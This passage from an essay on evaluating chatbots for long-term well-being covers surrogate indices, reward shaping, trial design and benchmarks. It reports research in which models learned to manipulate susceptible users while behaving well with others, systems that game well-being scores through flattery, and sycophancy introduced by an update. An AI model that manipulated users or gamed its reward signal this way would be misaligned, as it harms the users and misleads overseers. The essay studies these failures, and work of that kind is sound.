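She then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and compares the groups' averages. If the relation is linear, this amounts to multiplying the treatment's effect on each signal by that signal's weight in the prediction and adding up the results.

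Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They used data from the first six quarters in Riverside, along with records from other sites, to predict the programme's effect on employment in Riverside over nine years. The prediction was close to the effect measured over the full nine years, and its standard error was 35 per cent smaller.

The estimate is correct only under three assumptions. The experiment must compare similar groups, which random assignment ensures. The relation between early signals and later outcomes must be the same in both datasets. The most demanding assumption is surrogacy, which requires that the treatment affect the later outcome only through the early signals. If the researcher already knows someone's early signals and background, learning which treatment they had must not improve her prediction of the outcome.

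The month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots illustrates how the index could predict a gain that doesn't occur. Suppose surveys show that a mood score 10 points higher after a conversation is associated with emotional health that is 0.3 standard deviations better. Warm models raised mood by 2.5 points, so the index would predict a gain of about 0.08 standard deviations. The trial found no gain and nearly ruled out one that large. Mood probably predicts health partly because people whose lives are going well tend to be in better moods and better health, and a chatbot that lifts mood for an hour leaves the rest of their lives unchanged. Warmth could also have harmed health in some way that mood didn't reflect. Either explanation would violate surrogacy.

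Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks predict sales if people who click on informative adverts often buy the product. But a clickbait advert gets many clicks from people who have no interest in buying, so its clicks overestimate its sales. Adding time spent on the seller's website would reduce this error, so the researchers recommend using several signals. They also show that a company can never tell from the two sets of data whether surrogacy holds, so it needs at least one experiment that runs to the end.

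*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) reports a clear violation of surrogacy in real data, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) adapts the method to cases where hidden factors distort the comparison. In *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues note that a permanent change to a service breaks the surrogacy assumption by definition, since it keeps affecting people after the early signals are measured. They also warn that the method's narrow margins of error don't account for errors in its assumptions.

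A company could train a system by building a model that predicts the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, then rewarding replies that improve the predicted outcome. Anderson and colleagues place the cost of this method between that of per-reply markers and that of full follow-up. It is riskier than using the same model to evaluate a finished system, because training searches through huge numbers of replies and is likely to find some that raise the prediction without improving the outcome.

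### Comparing whole histories

The most direct method compares two users' complete conversations with a system over several months, along with what each user reports at the end. The company marks the conversation history that ended in less regret or greater clarity as the better one and trains the model to make such histories more likely. Anderson and colleagues note that this avoids working out what each reply contributed, but someone has to collect the outcomes over time.

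Luck makes the comparisons noisy. A user whose partner was only tired will probably regret less than one whose partner left, whatever their chatbots said. The company therefore has to assign systems at random and average over many people. Suppose the better of two systems leads to less regret in 55 per cent of pairs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, the company would need to follow about 780 pairs, or 1,560 people, for months. Preference training usually relies on many thousands of comparisons, so whole histories are more practical for checking a system than for training one.

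### Spreading a distant reward over earlier replies

If the only reward comes in spring, a model gets no guidance about the first ninety evenings. Potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, spreads the reward over earlier steps. The developer picks a function Φ that estimates how promising each situation is, and replaces the reward r for moving from situation s to situation s′ with:

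r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the real reward is 1 if the woman knows where she stands by spring and 0 if she doesn't. Let Φ be the estimated chance that she will, and let γ be 1.

| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Real reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She lists what she has noticed | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | +0.1 |
| She rehearses the conversation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.2 |
| She talks to her partner | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.4 |
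| Spring comes and she knows where she stands | 0.9 | 0 (the end) | 1 | +0.1 |

The shaped rewards add up to 0.8, which is the real reward of 1 minus the starting estimate of 0.2. If the chatbot had reassured her every night and she still didn't know by spring, the total would have been 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. The second history scores 1 less than the first, with or without shaping. The intermediate estimates cancel out, so even a bad choice of Φ doesn't change which behaviour is best, though it can slow down learning.

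An ordinary bonus doesn't provide this protection. If the chatbot earned 0.1 points every time she rehearsed, it could collect 9 points by having her rehearse on ninety evenings without ever talking to him. Under potential-based shaping, the chatbot earns nothing for a rehearsal that gets her no closer to knowing.

But even with shaping, the company has to choose what to reward in spring. Anderson and colleagues stress that someone still has to specify the long-term goal. If the company rewarded the model when people were still using the chatbot every day, shaping would teach the model to bring that about more efficiently.

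### Adding objectives up or setting limits

A company that cares about both comfort now and functioning later has to combine them. It can give each a weight and add them up, or maximise one while setting a minimum for the other. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to sharpen an angry resignation letter. The figures are invented points of well-being.

| Reply | Comfort this week | Functioning after three months | Sum |
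|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpens the letter and cheers him on | +9 | −3 | +6 |
| Tidies the letter and suggests sleeping on it | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Asks how he will pay the rent | −3 | +5 | +2 |

With equal weights, the cheering reply wins. If the company instead maximises comfort but excludes any reply that lowers later functioning, the suggestion to sleep on it wins.

Adjusting the weights would never produce that result. If w is the weight on later functioning, each reply scores:

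(1 − w) × comfort + w × functioning

The cheering reply scores highest when w is below 0.6, and the question about rent scores highest when w is above 0.6. At 0.6 those two tie at 1.8, while the suggestion to sleep on it scores 1.4. With a weighted sum, there may be no weight at which a moderate reply scores highest, even if no other reply is better on both counts.

A limit rules out any reply that lowers later functioning by even 0.1 points, however much comfort it gives, and the company can seldom measure effects that small. Common methods of constrained training also apply the limit only to the average across replies, not to each reply. A model could then cheer on five men in every eight and ask the other three about rent. This would harm the five it cheered on, but average functioning would be unchanged, so the company would still meet its limit. Average comfort would be +4.5, well above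 the +2 from telling everyone to sleep on it.

Anderson and colleagues would treat support, truthfulness and users' control over their own decisions as separate targets, weighted according to the context and the role the user has chosen. They would also set explicit limits on failures such as manipulation and unjustified agreement. Laukkonen and colleagues caution against treating well-being as a single quantity to maximise, because people should direct their own lives. Limits fit that view better than a single total, although the company still has to decide where to set them.

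### What recommender systems learned

Companies that run recommender systems have tried for years to account for what happens after the first click. In 2026, Sigerson and colleagues published what 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and 4 universities had learned about judging long-term effects from short experiments. Most such experiments last between three days and three months. In the paper's standard problem, a company has a week of data on clicks, likes and return visits and wants to predict how a change will affect the number of daily users six months later.

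The participants agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually point in the same direction. In 200 experiments reviewed by Netflix researchers, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. The best predictor of a long-term effect on a measure was often the short-term effect on the same measure.

Changes to content quality were one of the exceptions. Facebook stopped filtering out clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month they were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time fell by 0.5 per cent in three weeks, recovered within three months and then rose above that of the comparison group. Making a chatbot more honest, or less flattering, seems closer to these changes than to moving a button. If so, a two-week test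 could easily show the opposite of the long-term effect.

Predictors also stop working once people optimize for them. One participant described a platform where activity at seven days had predicted activity at sixty. A team could raise the seven-day figure by sending everyone a weekly notification, but the figure would then no longer predict activity at sixty days.

However, the long-term outcome in almost all of this work is revenue or use of the product, not well-being. The Facebook result shows that people eventually used a clickbait-filled feed less, but not whether those who stayed were better off. The woman who asks about her partner every night would count as a success at six months because she was still using the product. Denton and colleagues warn that optimising for retention can worsen problems such as addiction. They note that a few platforms have tried asking users directly about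 their well-being, or nudging them towards healthier habits, but that nobody has settled how to measure or optimise well-being.

### When the system changes the person or picks the target

A company could train a system on later outcomes by asking users later whether it had done them good. But users may say yes because the system improved their lives or because it changed what they want from it. Micah Carroll and colleagues showed in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that common training methods can reward systems for changing what users want. The sycophancy and companionship trials have since found changes of this kind.

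No obvious rule solves this. If the company judges the system by what the woman wants in spring, it rewards the system for changing what she wants. If it uses what she wanted in the autumn, it treats everything she has learned since as an error. It could allow only the changes that would have happened without the chatbot, but it can't observe what those would have been. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of the goal and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or was too cautious to be of much use.

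In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to identify and manipulate these users while behaving well with everyone else, even when only 2 per cent were susceptible. Extra safety training and a second model acting as judge were meant to prevent this, but they sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

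Suppose 2 per cent of users are susceptible to manipulation, and a manipulative reply scores one point more than an honest one with them and one point less with everyone else. Manipulating every user would lower the average score by 0.96 points, so training would remove the behaviour. But training would slightly favour a system that manipulated only the susceptible users, because its average score would rise by 0.02 points. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would expect to find two examples, and would find none about 13 per cent of the time.

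The users in this experiment were simulated, so it shows that the incentive exists but not how often deployed systems act on it. Asking for ratings later helps only if the person has learned the outcome by then. In the study of Claude conversations, users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings. If a company trained a system to reduce regret, the easiest method might be to persuade people that they had nothing to regret.

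### Raising the score without the substance

Switching from pleasure to meaning wouldn't remove this problem, because a company would probably measure meaning with a questionnaire. Suppose helping the woman repair her relationship works one time in three and raises her meaning score by 6 points when it does, for an average gain of 2. Telling her every night that her patience is a form of love nearly always works and raises the score by 3 points. A system trained on the score would learn to praise her patience, even if the company waited a year to give her the questionnaire, as long as the praise continued.

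Using several questionnaires is a partial defence because, as Athey and colleagues point out, having more than one test makes it harder to succeed by teaching to the test. This works when a trick raises one score without raising the others. But a flattering account of someone's life could raise her scores for meaning, growth, relationships and self-acceptance together, because all of them depend on how she sees herself.

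A company can check some eudaimonic goods more rigorously. It can test how well a student programs without the chatbot, and the chatbot's earlier praise won't affect whether her code runs. It could also ask the woman whether she has talked to her partner, though she might misreport the answer. Whether her waiting was devotion or avoidance is harder to check because it is a matter of judgement, and after a year of nightly conversations the system would have done much to shape hers.

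## Choosing measures for a conversational system

A system can learn to raise whatever score it is trained on, so a company has to keep some measures out of training. The choice of measures depends on whether the company will use them to train the system, test a new version before release, or monitor it afterwards.

### Training, testing and monitoring

Training needs a huge number of scores, each attached to a particular reply or conversation. The best training signals are those that are hard to fake, such as whether code runs or whether a reply states as fact something that couldn't be known from the information available to the model. A questionnaire about purpose in life that a few thousand people fill in every two months gives far too few scores for training.

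That questionnaire is much more useful as a release test. The company has only a few finished versions to compare, so it can randomly assign people to them and wait for their answers. It only has to work out which version left people better off, not which reply helped them.

Monitoring after release covers what a trial misses, such as rare crises, slow changes and children who gave a false age. It has to be cheap and continuous, so it will mostly consist of software that classifies conversations, plus a short survey of a random sample of users. Without a comparison group, monitoring can't show what caused a change. A company can create one by keeping a small random group of users on the old version, much as Facebook kept some users on an unfiltered feed.

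Anderson and colleagues suggest asking volunteers how they are days or weeks later, and using the answers to evaluate systems at first, then to train them once researchers have validated the answers. This order is sensible, but a company that trains on a measure can no longer use it as a test and needs a new one. Anderson and colleagues also want companies to repeat the same tests after every major update, and to compare which groups of users get agreement, disagreement or refusals. Repeating the tests matters because an update can make a previously acceptable model sycophantic, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

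### A panel of five measures

A single number is unreliable for any of these purposes because very different events can produce the same value. Suppose conversations with a chatbot become 20 per cent longer. *Eudaimonic HCI* (2026), a research agenda for technology that supports purpose and growth, points out that a long session may mean someone is absorbed in what they are doing, struggling with a task or scrolling mindlessly. A company that also asked people whether they had made progress could begin to tell these apart.

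A reasonable panel has five parts:

- **A session rating** shows whether the system gave people what they wanted, and a sudden fall is often the first sign that something has broken.
- **Momentary affect**, or how people feel when asked, shows whether comfort outlasts the conversation, provided the company asks at random times of day.
- **A measure of needs or functioning** can detect losses that don't feel unpleasant, such as becoming less able to decide things alone.
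- **A later outcome** shows whether the system helped with what people came for.
- **A measure of harm or dependence** looks for people whom the averages hide, so the company should report it as a share of users.

The table suggests what to measure in four kinds of system.

| | Work assistant | Tutor | Companion | Mental-health support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session rating | Did it do the task? | Was the explanation clear? | Was it good company? | Did you feel understood? |
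| Momentary affect | Frustration during the working day | Interest or boredom while studying | Mood at random times of day | Distress some hours after a session |
| Needs or functioning | Feeling competent and in control at work | Solving the next problem without help | Closeness to other people | Coping with work, meals and sleep |
| Later outcome | Errors that surface within a month | A test without AI after several weeks | Loneliness at eight weeks | Symptoms at three months |
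| Harm or dependence | Failing to notice planted mistakes | Share of exercises copied | Trying to cut down and failing | Missed crises; putting off human care |

How much weight each measure should get depends on the system. People can usually tell whether a work assistant has done the job, so its session rating can count for a lot, and asking them about meaning in life after every task would only annoy them. Evaluating a tutor requires the test without AI, because students who copy answers may sincerely feel more competent.

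Enjoyment is much of the point of a companion chatbot, so mood matters in its own right. The question about closeness has to specify other people, or a user who felt close only to the chatbot would score well. In mental-health support, a useful session can be upsetting, so the session rating is a poor guide to whether the session helped. A rise in missed crises should stop the release of a mental-health system, whatever else has improved.

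Anderson and colleagues recommend measuring the later outcome with established questionnaires, such as the PERMA-Profiler, alongside measures specific to the decision or behaviour in question. The specific measures will often be more sensitive. If a man wants to stop quarrelling with his son, the number of quarrels is more likely to change within two months than his satisfaction with life.

### Two versions of a companion

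Suppose a company has two versions of a companion chatbot (all results in this example are invented). Version A ends most replies with a question or a teaser that keeps the conversation going. Version B is just as warm, but it lets conversations end and sometimes asks about people the user has mentioned. The company randomly assigns each new adult user to one version for eight weeks without telling them how the versions differ.

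Before it sees any results, the company writes down how it will decide:

1. The main outcome is loneliness at eight weeks. If one version does better, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference excludes zero, that version becomes the candidate for release.
2. The candidate fails if the intervals leave room for a loss of more than 0.1 standard deviations in everyday mood or in closeness to others, or for a rise of more than one percentage point in the share of users who have tried to cut down and failed. If it fails, the company releases neither version.
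3. If neither version does better on loneliness, the one with the higher session rating becomes the candidate, subject to the same limits.

A company that chose its main outcome after seeing the results could nearly always find one that favoured the version it liked. Even if the two versions were identical, testing five independent measures at the 5 per cent level would give a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, chance of at least one significant difference.

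The company also has to decide how many people to study. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each version needs about:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. The company needs about 1,570 people per version to detect d = 0.1 and about 390 to detect d = 0.2. Most of the effects on loneliness and social life in the longer trials were between 0.1 and 0.2, so a company that studied 390 people per version could easily miss a real effect.

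Measuring loneliness at the start as well as at the end can reduce the number of people needed. If starting and final scores correlate at ρ, adjusting for the starting score multiplies the required number by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.7, about 800 people per version would be enough to detect an effect of d = 0.1.

Suppose that 1,570 people per version answer at eight weeks, and that the company makes no such adjustment.

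| Measure | Version B compared with version A | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Session rating | 0.20 standard deviations lower | 0.27 to 0.13 lower |
| Everyday mood | 0.02 higher | 0.05 lower to 0.09 higher |
| Closeness to other people | 0.06 higher | 0.01 lower to 0.13 higher |
| Loneliness at eight weeks | 0.12 lower | 0.19 to 0.05 lower |
| Tried to cut down and failed | 4% against 6% | 3.5 to 0.5 points lower |

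Under the rule, the company releases version B. If it had relied on session ratings, it would have released version A, probably within days, because a gap of 0.20 can be detected with only 390 people per version. The gain from version B is small, since a random user of B would be less lonely than a random user of A about 53 times in 100. People enjoyed their conversations with B less, but their everyday mood was no worse, so even a hedonist would have little reason to object to releasing B.

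The decision would be harder if B had lowered everyday mood by 0.08, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.15. B would then fail because the interval extends past the limit of 0.1, but managers might want to relax the limit because B made people less lonely. They can't calculate how much daily pleasure is worth giving up for a reduction in loneliness. The limit is a value judgement, and the company should publish it so that others can dispute it.

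A trial of this size would also miss rare harms, so the company has to keep monitoring for them after release. The company would need about 7,750 people per version to detect a rise in a harm from 1 to 1.5 per cent of users, and about 23,500 to detect a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

### Drop-out, privacy and honest answers

If a quarter of participants don't answer at eight weeks, the company has to recruit about 2,100 people per version to end up with 1,570. Recruiting more people makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't remove the bias that results if the people who left differ from those who stayed.

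Among those who answered, B's users were less lonely than A's by 0.12 standard deviations. For the overall difference to be zero, the quarter of B's users who didn't answer would have to be lonelier than the quarter of A's who didn't by 0.36 standard deviations (0.75 × 0.12 = 0.25 × 0.36). That could happen if B put off the loneliest people. The company should therefore pay people who leave to answer a short final survey, even if they have deleted the app, and count everyone under the version they were first given.

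Privacy is less of an obstacle to a trial than it may seem, because a company with ten million users needs to follow only about 4,200 of them, or one in 2,400, and can ask for their consent first. Volunteers differ from other users, so the result may not hold for people who refused, but the comparison between versions is still fair if the company randomises volunteers after they agree. Answers about loneliness or suicidal thoughts could be valuable to advertisers, so it would be safer for outside researchers to store them separately from people's accounts and conversations.

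Self-report is harder to fix. The chatbot shouldn't ask the questions itself, since people may not want to disappoint it. Asking at random times avoids surveying people only when they feel good after a conversation. In the example, though, version B keeps asking about friends, so its users may report less loneliness because they have learned that seeing friends is the approved answer. With everyone's permission, the company could check by asking a friend or relative of some participants how often they meet. For a work assistant or a tutor, it can test what people can do instead of asking them.

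### What the existing benchmarks score

Eight weeks is too long to wait for a verdict on every candidate version, so several groups have built quicker tests.

*AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, by the blogger amandango, describes a tool for rating each interaction with an AI system. Users report how the interaction made them feel, whether it left them more able to make their own choices, and how far they achieved their goal. These questions cover pleasure, psychological needs and satisfied desires, so they are much better than a thumbs-up. But people answer them straight after the interaction, so the results are still session ratings. The dashboard also ranks apps publicly, even though different people choose different apps. A companion app that attracts unhappy users could rank below a coding assistant even if it helped its users more.

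Other benchmarks score the model's replies without involving users. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which the technology company Gloo directed. It has 1,229 questions on seven areas of life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than three quarters of the questions have correct answers, and many of these come from existing tests of subjects such as anatomy and philosophy. Language models playing experts score the replies to the rest. They also score replies on areas the question wasn't about, so advice on retirement savings can gain or lose marks for how it treats the user's family.

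The benchmark combines the seven scores by geometric mean, the seventh root of their product, which is meant to keep strengths in some areas from offsetting a weakness in another. But the penalty for a low score is severe only when that score is close to zero. The top model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43 for faith and between 66 and 88 in the other six areas, and its geometric mean was 72, one point below its ordinary average.

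The judges may also reward sounding helpful more than being right. On health questions with known answers, Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, got 23 per cent right, about the same as guessing among four options, while o3 got 78 per cent. Yet the judges gave Llama's written health advice 88 and o3's 92. The written questions may have been easier, but a test of whether advice supports people's health should probably separate these models by more than four points.

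The faith score shows how much a benchmark's results depend on whose list of goods it uses. Hilliard and colleagues built on the work of Tyler VanderWeele at Harvard, who treats religious community as a path to flourishing rather than a component of it, but they added faith as a separate area. Models averaged 35 on faith, their lowest score, which a secular user might not consider a fault.

HumaneBench, from Building Humane Technology, tests models on 800 scenarios against eight principles, such as respecting people's attention and prioritising their long-term well-being. In *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing*, Bellan (2025) reports that three AI models scored replies and that people also scored some by hand. The benchmark tested each model with its normal settings, with instructions to follow the principles and with instructions to disregard them.

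Rumage (2025), in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*, reports that all the models behaved acceptably on most criteria with normal settings. But Bellan reports that nearly all of them failed to respect users' attention, for instance by encouraging more conversation after someone had been chatting for hours. When told to disregard people's well-being, 71 per cent of models turned harmful according to Bellan, and 67 per cent according to ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails*. The figures are compatible because both represent ten models, out of totals of 14 and 15 respectively.

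Rumage explains that the hostile instructions were meant to imitate how a user's language might steer a model. But a lonely person who says she needs the chatbot is not telling it to ignore her well-being. The test is more relevant to companion apps, whose makers write standing instructions for a model that another company built. The judges were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have favoured GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the models that came first and second for long-term well-being. Hilliard and colleagues mention a similar worry about their own benchmark, which used one OpenAI model as a judge and ranked another first.

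The largest of these tests is ImpactBench, which Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They took 809 good and bad behaviours from 26 benchmarks and wrote three situations for each, in versions for a teenager and an adult. A language model then played the user in six-turn conversations with ten models, and another model judged whether the behaviour had occurred. The ten models showed the good behaviours in 68.7 per cent of tests but avoided the bad ones in only 53.1 per cent.

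MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports that the models did worst at supporting users' learning. In one conversation, a model began by asking for a student's own ideas and ended by supplying a complete essay, a failure that a test of single replies would have missed. In emotional conversations, models avoided inviting further engagement only 1.7 per cent of the time. These were stress tests in which the simulated user pushed the model towards failure, so the figures don't measure how often these failures happen in ordinary use.

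Outside experts checked a sample covering 18 of the behaviours, and their majority view matched the automated judge's in 83.3 per cent of cases. But the experts often disagreed among themselves. Their agreement ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 depending on the behaviour, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When experts can't agree whether a reply undermined someone's autonomy, a match with their majority view is weaker evidence that the automated judge is right.

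Ruan and colleagues propose much broader metrics of flourishing, covering physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They also define a "return on flourishing", the change in flourishing divided by the resources spent on it. They warn that sickness absence, one of the records they would use, may rise because people's health is worse or because they have better access to care. They haven't calibrated the weights, and they say the measure is not ready to serve as a reward function for AI.

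| Measure | What it scores | Who or what scores it | Evidence that it predicts how people fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Wellbeing Dashboard | Feelings, needs and goals after one interaction | Users | None offered beyond the argument that it should |
| Flourishing AI Benchmark | Correct answers and written advice in seven areas | Answer keys and language models | None reported |
| HumaneBench | Replies to 800 scenarios, on eight principles | People and three language models | None reported |
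| ImpactBench | 809 behaviours in simulated conversations | A language model, with expert checks | None yet; its makers call this an essential next step |
| Flourishing metrics | Six kinds of well-being, in people and communities | Surveys and existing records | The surveys measure people directly, but nobody has tried the whole framework |

Nobody appears to have shown that a model with a higher score on any of these benchmarks leaves its users better off. Weak validation is common in the field. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks, of which only 16 per cent included any statistical testing.

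Researchers could begin to fill this gap with models that have already been through a trial, such as the warm and cold chatbots in the month-long trial. ImpactBench counts pet names and terms of endearment as a failure, and models avoided them in only 13.3 per cent of the relevant tests. In the trial, warmth had no clear effect on emotional health but slightly increased signs of dependence. A benchmark that treated warmth as a risk of dependence would therefore have had some support, but treating it as a threat to mental health would have been wrong on average.

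Until someone does this work, a company can use benchmarks to reject versions that behave obviously badly and notice when an update has changed a model, but a high score doesn't show that a system is good for people.

### What developers aim at and what they publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want more than users' approval. In its 2025 statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, rules out sycophancy, and a section added in October 2025 on supporting people's ties to the wider world discourages language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Anthropic writes in its constitution for Claude that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about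 us is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion.

The companies mostly publish findings about replies and conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. It also reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97 per cent of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50 per cent for the previous version. It said it would add such tests to its standard checks before release. Anthropic reported in 2025 that people who came to Claude for emotional support tended to sound slightly more positive by the end of the conversation, but it couldn't tell whether this lasted. Its later study of disempowerment also relied on what people had typed.

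These figures are useful for monitoring, and both companies deserve some credit for publishing unflattering ones. But the companies' aims concern people's lives after the conversation, and neither appears to follow up with users as a routine part of releasing a model. OpenAI's four-week study with the MIT Media Lab shows that it could. Anderson and colleagues want any company that markets a well-being mode to state what the mode optimises for and how the company evaluates it. They also want developers to publish summaries showing whether each update has made a model more affirming or more withholding in the same situations.

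### What the law requires companies to count

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many such referrals they made. They must use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, and the reports must not include personal information.

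This covers only part of the harm row in the panel. The number of referrals is also ambiguous, because it can rise when more users are in danger or when the operator gets better at noticing them. To interpret it, the state would need to know how many users were at risk and how many of those the system missed.

China has gone further towards measuring dependence. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. A draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction, and to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A time limit is easy to check, but it would catch a lonely man's one long conversation on a Sunday and miss a woman who seeks ten minutes of reassurance every night. Assessing everyone's emotions could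 identify her, but the provider would then hold a running record of how millions of people feel.
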